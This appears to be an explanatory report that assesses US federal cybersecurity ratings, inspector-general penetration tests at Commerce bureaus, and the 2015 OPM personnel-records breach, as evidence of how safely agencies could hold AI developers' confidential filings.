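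As of December 2025, Commerce OIG still ranked cybersecurity as the department's top management challenge. The department had made security monitoring a priority, but the monitoring program relied on data that were often missing or wrong, and leaders had not made the bureaus install a required security tool. The chief information officer's office was 35 percent short of staff. In March 2026, Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) repeated that the program could not be considered effective overall.

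These ratings cover the whole department, and the inspector general found that bureaus apply the rules unevenly. The systems NIST's AI testers use may therefore be much better than a 2, or worse, and a developer that sends them a model can't tell which from the published figures. The low rating for Detect is still a concern, because monitoring of the department's networks may be what reveals an intruder quietly copying files.

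### Do better ratings go with fewer breaches?

Individual breaches provide evidence both for and against the idea that ratings predict breaches. In June 2023, hackers based in China used a flaw in Microsoft's cloud software to get into email accounts at the Commerce and State departments. Inspectors general had rated both departments at level 2 for Detect the year before. Those low ratings are consistent with the idea, although the flaw was in Microsoft's product.

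By contrast, Homeland Security's inspector general rated the department effective in 2022, but hackers broke into its information network in the summer of 2026. The rating was four years old by then, and a department's security can change a great deal in that time. GAO plans to examine the intrusion and is expected to fault the department for telling Congress late, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*.

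A better test would compare many agencies over several years. CIGIE used a statistical analysis to test whether the ratings for each function matched the overall rating, but it did not include breaches. Pang and Tanriverdi (2017) came much closer to the better test in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, which studied 24 large agencies, including Defense, over fiscal years 2012 to 2015. Inspectors general at the time answered 91 questions, and each agency received a score from 0 to 100. The average was 74.

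Pang and Tanriverdi compared these scores with the number of security incidents each agency reported. They used a fixed effects model, which essentially compares each agency with itself in other years, so the results aren't skewed by some departments always being more attractive to spies. They also controlled for budget, staff numbers, security spending and other factors.

Their model lets the benefit of a good score depend on how much an agency spends on new computer systems. One extra point on the score changes the logarithm of the number of incidents by

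b + c × D

where D is the percentage of the agency's technology spending over the previous five years that went on new or modernized systems. For lost or stolen equipment, b is −0.055 and c is about 0.001. D averaged 23 percent, which gives −0.032, or about 3 percent fewer incidents for each extra point. The benefit was larger at agencies that relied more on old systems.

The link was weaker for all incidents taken together, where b is −0.008 and c rounds to zero. An extra point went with less than 1 percent fewer incidents, and the result met only a loose standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1). An extra point went with about 3 percent fewer incidents involving fake emails and similar tricks, and about 3 percent fewer involving malicious software. For a company worried about stolen files, these two types of incident matter more than lost laptops.

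Incidents were more strongly linked to modernization than to the scores. When the share of spending on new systems rose by one percentage point, incidents fell by about 5 percent. The journal version, *Strategic roles of IT modernization and cloud migration in reducing cybersecurity risks* (2022), reports 5.6 percent. A company might therefore learn as much from the age of the computers that hold its filing as from the agency's rating.

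The results on security spending changed with the statistical method, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these numbers. In the main model, agencies that spent more on security reported more incidents. When Pang and Tanriverdi reran the analysis with a method designed for counts, higher spending was associated with fewer incidents. They also cite a 2014 health care study by Kwon and Johnson, which found that spending on security before an incident did more good than spending after one.

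An agency can only report the incidents it notices. If it buys better monitoring, its rating and its incident count may both go up, making the improvement look like a failure. This may be why agencies with higher scores reported slightly more cases of staff mishandling data. A low incident count at a department with poor detection, such as Commerce, is also weak evidence of safety.

Attackers also put more effort into agencies with more to steal. The fixed-effects method accounts for this only if an agency's appeal to attackers stays the same. An office that starts to receive details of unreleased AI models becomes a more attractive target, whatever its last score was. Pang and Tanriverdi found more incidents at agencies whose staff worked in fewer places, and suggest that attackers prefer data that is kept together. If so, a single store for AI filings would need better protection than the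 average government system.

The incident counts also aren't directly comparable from year to year. Incidents reported by federal agencies fell 60 percent, from 77,183 in 2015 to 30,899 in 2016, after OMB stopped requiring agencies to report incidents that did not affect their operations. The figure for a single year can also change. GAO, citing OMB, gives 30,659 incidents for fiscal year 2022, but *OMB details increase in agency cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report* (Livesay, 2024) shows that OMB later used 29,319. The increase in 2023 was 9.9 percent from the lower figure and about 5 percent from the higher one.

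Incident counts also don't measure severity. A lost phone and the 2015 theft of millions of federal personnel records could each count as one incident. Pang and Tanriverdi had no data on the size of the incidents, who was behind them or which systems they hit, so their results provide little evidence about the rare, serious theft that an AI company has most reason to fear. They also checked their findings against a separate list of publicly known breaches of personal data. Old systems were again associated with more deliberate breaches at agencies with weak scores, but the list averaged only about one breach per agency every three years.

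The study also doesn't show that ratings predict breaches, because it matched scores with incidents from the same year, and a bad breach may itself lead an inspector general to lower an agency's score. A proper test would compare one year's ratings, on the five maturity levels that have replaced the old 100-point score, with serious breaches in the following years. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to treat a low rating as a sign of bad habits that make a breach more likely, and a high one as mild reassurance.

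### Doubts about the metrics, and the case for keeping them

Many people who work with the metrics share these doubts. GAO surveyed the 24 large agencies and their inspectors general. The information chiefs at 12 agencies, and 10 of the 23 inspectors general who answered, believed the FISMA metrics do not always accurately show whether a security program is effective. Fifteen information chiefs and nine inspectors general wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance.

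One agency gave GAO an example of how a metric can mislead. Suppose nine of an agency's ten systems are single servers that encrypt their stored data, and the tenth is made up of 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data and encrypt none of it. The agency can report that 90 percent of its systems use encryption, although fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its machines do. Chief information officers report this metric themselves, separately from the IG metrics, but an inspector general who counts by system could make the same mistake.

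Officials told GAO that small agencies tend to get more thorough audits, while evaluators at large departments spend more time on policies and have little time to test each division. Some inspectors general suggested separate metrics for agencies of different sizes. GAO recommended that OMB take size and risk into account. It also wanted new questions about why programs fail, since 21 of the 24 inspectors general at least partly blamed a lack of accountability among managers, and 19 blamed a shortage of resources.

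OMB has a fair argument for keeping one scale. Nobody could compare Commerce with the EPA if each group of agencies had its own questions, or tell whether Commerce was improving if the questions changed heavily every year. OMB also defends the freedom of inspectors general to adapt their verdicts. In 2022 GAO asked OMB for a more precise overall rating than "effective" or "not effective", and OMB refused, citing the need for flexibility.

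OMB's two positions are in tension. A common scale is useful because it allows comparisons, but inspectors general can pass one agency at level 3 and fail another with higher scores, which removes much of that usefulness. The ratings for each function are still easier to compare than the verdicts, so inspectors general could keep their discretion if they always published those ratings alongside the verdict. OMB told GAO in January 2025 that it was acting on the two recommendations about the metrics but gave no details, and GAO still listed both as open the following month. The questions are unchanged for fiscal year 2026, so that year's ratings should at least be easier to compare with those for 2025.

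## What happened when auditors simulated attacks

In a simulated attack, auditors imitate an intruder, with the agency's permission, to see whether its staff notice and respond. This tests defenses more directly than a rating does. The Commerce Department's inspector general has simulated attacks on several of the department's offices, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which did badly.

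The bureau proposed a rule on AI developers' reports in 2024 but never finished it, so it did not collect the reports. It does handle other confidential filings, including applications for licenses to export sensitive technology. How it protects those filings is the best available evidence of how it might have protected the AI reports.

### The 2025 evaluation of the Bureau of Industry and Security

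The Commerce Department OIG began the work in May 2024 by sending the bureau's head a notice, *Evaluation of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Cyber Incident Detection* (2024), so the bureau's leadership knew that auditors were examining how well it detected attacks. A few trusted insiders at the bureau and the department helped coordinate the tests.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published the findings in June 2025 in *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks*. The testers started from inside the bureau's networks, playing either an outsider who had already broken in or a disloyal employee. They based their actions on ATT&CK, a public catalog of real attackers' methods kept by the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, and covered 11 of its categories, such as stealing passwords and copying data out. They took only fictitious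 data. They tested three networks, which the inspector general calls A, B and C to avoid identifying them.

The bureau detected none of the testers' activity on Network A, even when the testers tried to set off its alarms. None of the machines the inspector general reviewed there had endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for malicious activity. The network's security plan required the software, and managers had wrongly recorded in 2022 that the department was supplying it.

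Networks B and C did have the software, and staff responded when it raised an alert. But the testers avoided alerts for about nine days, until they tried to trigger one. Staff could have used the same software to search for hidden intruders, a practice called threat hunting. The department's rules made that optional, and the bureau had chosen not to.

The testers also sent more than 100,000 fictitious personal and business records out of the three networks. The bureau had no tool to stop sensitive data from leaving and learned of the loss four days later, while reviewing the incident. It might not have done that review if the testers had not given themselves away. Such a delay would matter a great deal if the stolen file described an unpatched software flaw.

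Once alerted, staff tried to shut out the testers but did not discover how they were getting in. They disabled one account but left a linked administrator's account active. They blocked an internet address on Network B but not on the other two networks. The bureau's response plan called for removing an attacker's software but included no instructions for doing so, and each responder had to improvise.

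### Open doors and shared passwords

Network B held the most sensitive data of the three, and the bureau meant to limit the network's connections to the internet. The testers got around those limits because staff had set up the control incorrectly. Another mistake let ordinary users run commands meant only for administrators. The bureau had also failed to separate the networks properly, so an intruder could use Network A, where nobody would notice, to reach the data on Network B.

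Companies would probably worry most about the program that processes export license applications. Staff are supposed to see only the cases assigned to them, but a user the inspector general observed could open another office's files. Managers confirmed that the program could not restrict access. One stolen account or dishonest employee could therefore expose all the sensitive data in the program. California allows only staff with a specific need to know to see AI companies' internal-use reports, a rule that would be hard to enforce on software like this.

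The bureau had a strong login system based on identity cards and devices that generate one-time codes, but it left employees' original passwords active, which gave intruders a way around it. The testers guessed the passwords of 847 of 6,638 accounts, or 13 percent, and 814 of those accounts still used the help desk's default password. After security staff locked the testers out, the help desk gave them an administrator's password without checking who they were.

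The testers also found 20 files containing about 120 unprotected logins for federal systems and personal web services. Three employees had stored login details for a classified system on an unclassified network, though one had stored only partial details. The department judged the risk low because the accounts were inactive or the passwords had expired. The inspector general pointed out that the logins had probably worked once, and that people often make only small changes when they replace a password.

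The inspector general made 13 recommendations: four on detecting and responding to attacks, four on network settings and access, and five on passwords and other login details. The bureau agreed with all of them. In a letter dated May 15, 2025, it indicated that it had already acted on some, including the search for unprotected passwords, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog*.

Even so, Commerce OIG listed all 13 recommendations as unimplemented at the end of September 2025. All 13 were still listed on March 31, 2026, although by then the inspector general had approved the bureau's plan for carrying them out. The bureau may have done some of the work without finishing everything a recommendation called for. The one on unprotected passwords, for example, asked for regular searches as well as an immediate one.

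Nine months is a long time to leave a network without software that can detect an intruder, but such a delay is not unusual at Commerce. In March 2025, the department's unimplemented recommendations were about 22 months old on average, according to Commerce OIG.

### What auditors had found ten years earlier

The Commerce Department's inspector general had already examined the bureau a decade earlier, for *Lack of Basic Security Practices Hindered BIS' Continuous Monitoring Program* (2015). The auditors read documents, interviewed staff and scanned parts of two systems where a breach could do severe damage, but they did not simulate an attack.

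The bureau's strategy for monitoring its security met the department's rules, but the software it used to look for known flaws had been out of date for 15 months. Outside assessors had warned managers about this in 2013, before a senior official authorized the systems, but nobody had made a plan to fix it. Staff also hadn't read the results of their monthly scans for over a year. They told the auditors they were too busy with other priorities, such as correcting weaknesses found in the assessment for that authorization.

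The auditors scanned 28 servers and other components and found more than 400 serious flaws. More than 70 percent of them were on the five components that the security staff used for their own work. The security staff and the operations group each thought the other was installing patches on those machines.

Some of the problems were old. In 2009 the inspector general had reported that the bureau had no list of the hardware and software in its main export control system. The bureau marked this and other problems as fixed in 2011, but it had only updated its policies. The auditors found the same kinds of weakness on the same system more than five years after the original report.

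The faults in 2025 were mostly different, but the bureau had again left a basic protection to someone who was not providing it. In 2015, two groups had each left patching to the other. By 2025, the bureau had left the detection software on Network A to the department. The inspector general had asked in both 2009 and 2015 for a complete list of the software in use, which might have revealed the gap.

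### Tests of the Secretary's office and the Census Bureau

Other parts of Commerce had similar problems. In March 2022 the inspector general's staff carried out more than 70 test actions on the network of the Office of the Secretary, which helps run the whole department. The office's security team missed over 98 percent of them, according to Commerce Department OIG's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program Increase the Risk* (2023). The attacks were simple enough for a low-skilled intruder to carry out. A separate team that monitors the whole department noticed one of them by coincidence while updating its own software.

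The office's laptops had protective software, but a contractor had set part of it to record suspicious activity without blocking most of it. The contractor had also kept the manufacturer's default password, which anyone could find with a web search. The office took 24 days to change the password after the inspector general reported the problem.

Earlier security checks had missed these faults. Contractors had assessed the laptop software only by interviewing staff and reading the security plan. Nobody had assessed or authorized the server that controlled the software.

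The testers sent out batches of fictitious personal records more than 30 times without anyone noticing. A security tool blocked one other attempt and raised an alert, but the team that ran the tool did not respond to the alert. When security staff later examined the laptops the testers had used, they ran a scan that deleted some of the evidence. After a real theft, a mistake like that could leave an agency unable to tell a company which of its files were stolen.

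Officials blamed reorganizations, staff turnover and a lack of resources. The inspector general replied that the officials had no evidence that they had set priorities for security work during the previous two years. Commerce accepted all 14 recommendations.

The Census Bureau, also part of Commerce, objected more strongly to its own test. A team working for the inspector general tried and failed to break in from outside, FedScoop reported. The bureau then gave the team initial access inside its network. The team used it to take over an account with wide administrative powers and reach employees' personal information without being detected, according to Commerce Department OIG's *Simulated Internal Cyber Attack Gained Control of Critical Census Bureau System* (2022).

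The Census Bureau disputed this account because it had knowingly let the team in, according to The Record's *Census Bureau disputes Inspector General claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*. The objection is fair regarding the bureau's outer defenses, which held, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed what the team did next.

Starting a simulated attack from inside the network is also realistic. Employees and contractors are already inside, and outsiders sometimes get in by a route the agency does not control, as they did in the 2023 breach of Commerce's email. That breach also reached accounts at the Bureau of Industry and Security.

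### Which recommendations Commerce has closed

The table combines the inspector general's lists of unimplemented recommendations from September 2024 to March 2026.

| Office and year of report | How auditors tested it | Recommendations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015 | Scans, interviews and documents | 5 | All implemented by March 2025 |
| Census Bureau, 2022 | Simulated attack | 10 | Four open in September 2024; none listed by March 2025 |
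| Office of the Secretary, 2023 | Simulated attack | 14 | None listed by September 2024 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025 | Simulated attack | 13 | None implemented by March 2026 |

Commerce OIG's September 2024 list did not mention the Secretary's office, which suggests that the office had carried out all 14 recommendations within about 18 months. That is encouraging after such a poor result, but the lists do not describe the repairs. The bureau's 2011 fixes, which existed only on paper, show why recommendations marked as closed still need checking.

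The inspector general has checked some other repairs directly. Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) retested 71 flaws that members of the public had found on Commerce websites and that the department had marked as fixed. Fourteen, or 20 percent, were not fully fixed. Five were still where they had been reported, and the other nine were elsewhere on the same site, because staff had repaired only the location in the report. The rate could be different for internal networks, but a second simulated attack on the Bureau of Industry and Security would be better evidence of repair than a shorter list of open items.

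### Better results elsewhere

Some organizations do notice simulated attacks. The inspector general of HHS, the federal health department, tests hospitals and state agencies as well as the department's own offices. Its report *A Small Southeastern Hospital Had Effective Cybersecurity Controls* describes a hospital that detected the attacks and flagged them as suspicious. The hospital's defenses included a custom system for blocking unusual activity. It probably helped that a small hospital has less to monitor than a federal department.

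The inspector general found security gaps in the cloud systems of the HHS secretary's office, but the office's defenses against fake emails worked, according to the trade publication SC Media. The first round of emails targeted 127 employees, and there was no sign that anyone had opened them, perhaps because a filter had stopped them. In the second round, some of the 19 employees targeted tried to enter their passwords on a fake page, but the testers still could not get into their accounts. A good login system can evidently make up for human error, though leftover passwords undermined the one at the Bureau of Industry and Security.

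Tests of state governments are relevant too, because state offices receive the compulsory AI filings. HHS OIG's *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Penetration Tests* covers the systems that ten states and territories use to run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The systems' protections could generally stop simple attacks, and an intruder would probably have needed moderate to significant skill to get in. The states detected only some of the simulated attacks. These results are reassuring about ordinary criminals but much less so about a foreign intelligence service, which has the necessary skill. The tests did not cover the offices that handle AI filings.

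### How much a simulated attack can prove

A simulated attack shows what people and machines do, which can contradict the paperwork. An evaluator who relied on Network A's security plan would have believed that the network had detection software. Reading the written policies would not have revealed that the help desk gave an administrator's password to a caller it had not identified. The tests also produce figures a company can use, such as the nine days the testers went unnoticed.

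The tests confirmed Commerce's low yearly rating for detection, but a company could not have learned from that rating that one of the bureau's networks had no detection software, or that the license program let staff read one another's cases.

Test findings go out of date. The HHS inspector general tested eight of the department's divisions and called the results a "snapshot" in its *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Cyber Threat Hunt Audits*. Those tests took place in fiscal years 2016 and 2017, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and found weaknesses in areas including access controls and patching. The inspector general then conducted threat hunts on eight divisions' networks. The evaluation of the Bureau of Industry and Security ended in April 2025, and the bureau's networks may have become safer or more exposed since then.

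The result also depends on where the test starts and what kind of data it uses. Testers who start inside the network learn little about how hard it is to get in, and those who start outside may never reach the files. The fictitious records at Commerce included Social Security numbers, which software can recognize by their format. An AI company's risk summary is ordinary prose, so a tool that catches stolen personal records might miss it. To learn whether an agency could stop the theft of AI filings, testers would need to use fictitious AI filings.

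A good result is also harder to interpret than a bad one. Testers who get in unnoticed have exposed a problem, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers couldn't get in with the methods and time they had. The Census Bureau's outer defenses kept one team out, but a more patient attacker might have succeeded.

Few agencies face simulated attacks in a given year. The yearly evaluations do not require them, and they take time. The evaluation of the Bureau of Industry and Security lasted 11 months. The newsletter FEDweek notes that inspectors general at some other agencies have also simulated attacks. But inspectors general choose their targets, perhaps because they already suspect a problem, so nobody can estimate from these results how many agencies would fail.

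The public does not always learn the outcome. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general finished *Evaluation of the International Trade Administration's Cyber Incident Detection and Response* (2026), which covers another part of the department. The department asserted that the findings were controlled information and should not be public, so outsiders can't tell how that agency did or whether the evaluation included a simulated attack.

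The three simulated attacks at Commerce covered only 3 of the 13 operating units for which the inspector general tracks recommendations. NIST, which receives AI models for testing, was not one of those three units.

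## The 2015 theft of personnel records

In 2014 and early 2015, hackers copied records on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles personnel matters for the US government. OPM's inspector general had been reporting weak security there since at least 2007. The warnings were accurate but did not prevent the breach, partly because OPM was slow to act on them and partly because the most drastic warning came after the worst of the theft.

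### The audits from 2007 to 2014

Michael Esser, who ran the inspector general's audits, described their history to a House committee in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015). In fiscal year 2007 his office reported a material weakness because OPM lacked security policies and procedures. It widened the finding in 2009 because OPM had no central staff to enforce such policies. Each program office ran its own computer systems. The people in charge of security often had no background in it and had another full-time job.

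In 2010 the auditors added a material weakness to their findings because the paperwork for authorizations, the formal approvals that let systems operate, was incomplete, inconsistent and of poor quality. OPM issued new policies and templates the next year, and the auditors lowered the finding to a "significant deficiency," a less serious label. They dropped it in 2012, so OPM could evidently fix a problem its auditors had described, at least when the fix was better paperwork.

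The improvement lasted about two years. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (November 2014) found that OPM had missed the deadline for 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization that year. Those 11, out of 47 major systems, were operating without a valid authorization, which the auditors again called a material weakness. They blamed program offices that started the work too late or did not budget for it, and noted that officials faced no consequences when their systems lacked an authorization.

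Some of the 11 systems were among OPM's most sensitive. Two belonged to Federal Investigative Services, the office responsible for security clearance background checks. Two others were support systems that hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM operated itself. The inspector general's office co-owned another, a database for tracking its own audit recommendations.

The audit made 29 recommendations, several of which addressed weaknesses that an intruder could exploit more directly. OPM had no complete list of its servers and databases. Some of its scans for known flaws did not work properly, and it did not scan some servers at all. The tool that collected signs of an attack received data from only 80 percent of the major systems. None of the 47 major applications required employees to log in with a smart card, although OMB had told agencies to upgrade their systems for this by the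 beginning of fiscal year 2012.

### How the intruders got in and how OPM found them

Homeland Security's computer emergency team told OPM in March 2014 that someone was taking data from its network, according to the trade magazine GCN (2016). The intruder collected manuals and other information about OPM's systems. House investigators believed a second intruder may have used this material, SecurityWeek reported. The second intruder went unnoticed for nearly a year and took the background investigation files in July and August 2014, the personnel records that December and the fingerprints in early 2015.

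OPM discovered the second intrusion in April 2015 through suspicious traffic to a web address that resembled its own. Someone had registered the address a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. OPM called in the security company Cylance and installed its protective software on about 13,000 machines. Cylance's president told the news site Dark Reading, for the article *OPM Breach*, that Cylance found more than 2,000 pieces of malware.

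Accounts conflicted over who discovered the breach. The Wall Street Journal reported that another company, CyTech, had found it while demonstrating a product at OPM. Katherine Archuleta, OPM's director, told Congress that the agency had found it. Either way, the intruder had already taken all three sets of records by then.

House investigators thought a group called Axiom had probably carried out the first intrusion and one called Deep Panda the second, according to Federal News Network. They based this on the malware and on similarities to other hacks that researchers had publicly linked to those groups. CyberScoop reported that both groups are sponsored by the Chinese state, though the investigators avoided blaming China directly. Dilanian (2015) reported in *Officials say security lapses left system open to hackers* that the US government had "moderate confidence" that China was involved,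 and that China denied it. Nobody had made proof public at that point.

### What the records were worth to a foreign intelligence service

The intruders took background investigation data on 21.5 million people and personnel records on 4.2 million current and former federal employees. Many people were in both groups, so the total was about 22 million. The intruders also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*.

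A criminal could use the Social Security numbers and birth dates for fraud, but a foreign intelligence service would find the background files far more useful. Applicants for a security clearance fill out a form that is 127 pages long online. They disclose arrests, debts, drug and alcohol use and mental health problems, and name relatives and friends. At a House hearing on June 16, 2015, Representative Gerald Connolly pointed out that the files can also include unconfirmed rumors, such as a neighbor's suspicion that someone drinks too much.

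An intelligence service could use such details to blackmail officials or decide whom to approach. Representative Ron DeSantis feared that China now had a list of Chinese citizens who were in close contact with American officials. The theft also posed a risk to covert officers who posed as ordinary government employees. A foreign service might identify an officer whose name was missing from the stolen personnel records or whose entry looked wrong.

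OPM could not undo the damage by changing passwords. Tripwire's *Report Claims National Security Was Put at Risk* quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, warning that the data would stay valuable until the people in it "age off." The nearest equivalent to this data in AI filings is a finding about a model's dangerous capabilities.

### The recommendation to consider a shutdown

Under OMB's rules, a federal system should not operate without an authorization. In the 2014 audit, the inspector general therefore recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the 11 systems that lacked one. The chief information officer's office replied that managers would keep authorizations current and that OPM's work would not be interrupted. It also denied that the missing authorizations amounted to a material weakness. OPM did not shut down any of the systems.

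Archuleta defended the decision at the June 2015 hearing. She said she had to consider all of OPM's responsibilities, and that the recommendation came when the intruders were already in the network.

The first reason was stronger than the committee acknowledged. Turning off the two support systems would have stopped most of the systems OPM ran, probably including some that federal retirees and employees depended on. But the inspector general had asked the director only to *consider* a shutdown, and OPM could have judged the 11 systems one by one. It might reasonably have kept the support systems running and taken the two investigation systems offline until they had been assessed. Nothing in OPM's reply suggests that it considered this option.

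The second reason can't explain the refusal, because OPM did not know in November 2014 that the intruders were there, as Archuleta acknowledged at the hearing. But their presence does affect whether a shutdown would have helped.

The inspector general could not order a shutdown, but could repeat the recommendation in the next audit and in regular reports to Congress and OMB. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the Inspector General Act also provides for an urgent report to the agency's head, who must pass it to Congress within seven days. Homeland Security could not yet order a shutdown either. It gained the power to issue binding security directives when President Barack Obama signed a revision of FISMA on December 18, 2014, the month the intruder took the personnel records.

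The inspector general repeated the recommendation in 2015, and this time OPM partly agreed. It promised that when an authorization expired, officials would at least document a decision to keep the system running.

### Would following the audits have stopped the theft?

The table compares the progress of the audit with that of the intruders.

| Date | Auditors and OPM | Intruders |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | OPM learns of the first intrusion | Have already taken data from the network |
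| April 2014 | Auditors begin their yearly work | Register the false web address |
| July–August 2014 | Auditors are still at work | Take the background investigation files |
| September 18, 2014 | OPM receives the draft audit | Remain in the network |
| November 12, 2014 | The inspector general publishes the audit | Remain in the network |
| December 2014 | All 11 systems are still running | Take the personnel records |
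| Early 2015 | OPM is adding security tools | Take the fingerprints |
| April 2015 | OPM discovers the second intrusion | Lose their cover |

Shutting down all 11 systems on the day OPM received the draft would have been too late to save the background files. A shutdown that autumn might still have protected the fingerprints and personnel records, depending on which systems held them.

The Washington Times (2015) reported that OPM had ignored warnings to shut down "the very computer systems" that the hackers would use. The published audit is less specific. It names the offices that owned the unauthorized systems but not most of the systems. The hackers probably did use some of them, since the investigations office owned two and most of OPM's own systems ran on the two support systems. However, the stolen personnel records were in an Interior Department data center, according to the House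 Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). Shutting down OPM's own support systems might not have kept the hackers from reaching those records.

Authorizing the systems would not by itself have kept intruders out. The inspector general's office said that the assessments almost always uncover significant problems, but OPM would still have had to fix them, and it had already left many known problems unfixed. Most of its systems had planned repairs more than 120 days overdue.

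The weakness in OPM's logins probably mattered more. Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, said the hackers got into the network with stolen login details. A stolen password is of little use if the system also requires a smart card. According to Krebs on Security (2016), House investigators concluded that requiring a second proof of identity would have cut off the second intruder's continued access, although they could not fully establish how that intruder first got in.

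Accounts differ on how far OPM had progressed with smart cards. The auditors found that by the end of September 2014, more than 95 percent of its workstations required one to access the network, while GCN wrote that only a small fraction of the staff used a second proof of identity. Requiring a card at employees' desks would not necessarily stop someone who connected from elsewhere. The auditors had also warned that an intruder who got onto the network would not need a card to use any application.

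Better monitoring would probably have helped too. OPM installed Cylance's software only after the theft, and it then raised alarms across the network. Encryption might have helped less than lawmakers assumed. They were angry that OPM had not encrypted the Social Security numbers, but Ozment said that intruders with valid login details could have read encrypted data anyway.

The House Oversight Committee called the breach "preventable" in its summary of the investigation. The investigators wrote, more cautiously, that basic controls and quicker use of new tools could have delayed the theft, "potentially prevented" it or reduced the damage, as quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016). The committee's Republican majority produced the report, and its Democrats rejected parts of it.

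OPM's Office of the Inspector General conceded in its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) that the attack may have been impossible to prevent even on the most advanced network, although the office had the most to gain from saying that its advice would have worked. When Representative Elijah Cummings asked Esser at the hearing whether any of the uncorrected weaknesses had led to the breach, Esser replied that he did not know enough about how it had happened to answer.

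Stricter logins and better monitoring would probably have shortened the intrusion and reduced the losses, and the auditors had identified both weaknesses. But their warning about logins was one of many, and the lawmakers who questioned Archuleta spent much of their time on a shutdown that would have come too late to protect the most valuable files.

The audit also missed the intruder. The auditors worked from April to September 2014, and the intruder took the background files during that time. They were evaluating OPM's security program, and the law did not require them to look for intruders. In the same report, they lowered the long-standing finding on security management from a material weakness to a significant deficiency because OPM had approved ten more security officers. That was a fair judgment of OPM's plans, but it could have reassured readers when the network was already compromised.

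### OPM's defense

OPM argued that it had been improving its security before it discovered the breach, and that these improvements revealed the intruder. In a 2015 report, OPM listed 23 steps it had taken under Archuleta, including requiring a second proof of identity from all users with administrator powers. Donna Seymour, its chief information officer, told Congress that OPM had also added firewalls, reduced the number of users with administrator powers and required a second proof of identity for remote access. This work began after the March 2014 intrusion.

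Seymour said some of OPM's systems were too old to accept modern encryption, and Archuleta said the problems had built up over decades. But Esser said some of the breached systems were modern. Age also doesn't explain why OPM had no list of its servers, or why some of its scans failed because the tools lacked the right login details. Another excuse, lack of money, was partly reasonable. In *Inspector Finds Efforts to Assess, Fix OPM Data Breach in Disarray*, Rash (2015) blamed Congress for demanding results without paying for upgrades.

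### The rush to repair

OPM's main response to the breaches was to build a new computer environment, known as the Shell, and move all its systems there. The inspector general, Patrick McFarland, thought the plan would probably fail. On June 17, 2015, the day after the hearing, he sent Archuleta an urgent warning, *Flash Audit Alert* (2015). He called the management of the project "entirely inadequate" and questioned its estimated cost of $91 million, according to an Associated Press report. A week later he told Congress that the plan was "dangerous."

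In September, McFarland criticized OPM for dismissing his findings, according to *OPM's IT Security Overhaul Remains Under Scrutiny* (Nextgov, 2015). The following May, his office found that OPM had still not examined whether the move was the best option, ExecutiveGov reported. OPM later scrapped the original project, so McFarland had been right about the repair as well.

The project also made the authorization problem worse. In April 2015, the month OPM discovered the intruder, its chief information officer extended every authorization that had expired or would expire by September 2016, reasoning that each system would need a new one after the move anyway. But the move was at least five years from completion, and authorizations normally lasted three years. The inspector general warned that up to 23 major systems could operate without a thorough security assessment, about twice as many as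 before the theft became public.

OPM described the extension as a "risk-based" decision. The auditors replied that OPM could not have weighed the risks, because it had not assessed them. They found that OPM had adequately tested the protections on only 30 of 46 systems during the year, and that more than nine years had passed since it last tested all its systems in a single year.

OPM also said it was proud to have closed 77 percent of the recommendations from the audits of fiscal years 2007 to 2014 and from separate audits of individual systems. The auditors accepted the figure but pointed out that most of those closures were many years old. OPM had closed only 43 percent of the recommendations from the 2013 and 2014 yearly audits.

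In fiscal year 2016 OPM lifted the freeze and began an "Authorization Sprint," which it originally planned to finish in 30 days. It eventually did authorization work on all 28 systems whose approvals had expired. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management’s Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017) found serious faults in the results. The security plan for OPM's main network left out information about hardware and software, and the assessors had too little time to test a network of that size, so they probably missed weaknesses.

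OPM had known that the network's paperwork was flawed and had approved the network for one year instead of three. It said the sprint was meant to achieve an initial level of compliance. This shows how a count of authorized systems can mislead, since the count rose quickly but OPM learned much less about its weaknesses than the increase suggested. The auditors continued to report the material weakness.

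### OPM's security ten years later

Progress after that was slow. The inspector general made 47 recommendations in the fiscal year 2019 audit, as Edwards (2019) reported in *Inspector General's Office Audits OPM's FISMA Compliance Efforts*. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) rated the agency at level 2 overall, with an average of 2.49. The auditors rounded averages to the nearest level, so an average of 2.50 would have earned a level 3.

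Despite the low rating, OPM has made some substantial improvements since 2014. It now has a reliable list of its major systems, which the auditors rated at level 4, and it requires strong logins for ordinary users. It also produces risk assessments as part of authorizing each system.

Other weaknesses would still matter a great deal in a theft. OPM had not finished writing procedures for tracking what data it holds and where. Nineteen of the 55 systems the auditors examined failed the basic federal requirements for logging activity, so after a breach OPM might be unable to tell which files an intruder had opened. The auditors also found more than 740 security requirements that OPM had not fully met across 35 systems, but only 208 open plans for dealing with such weaknesses.

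OPM lost more than 1,000 employees, or 35 percent of its staff, between the end of 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO figures reported by HR Dive. The inspector general listed the effect of workforce cuts on the chief information officer's office among OPM's top management challenges for fiscal year 2026.

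## The 2016 intrusion into the SEC's filing system

In 2016, hackers used a flaw in EDGAR, the system through which companies file with the SEC, to copy unpublished company documents. SEC staff found and fixed the flaw that year, but the agency's chairman did not learn of the intrusion until August 2017.

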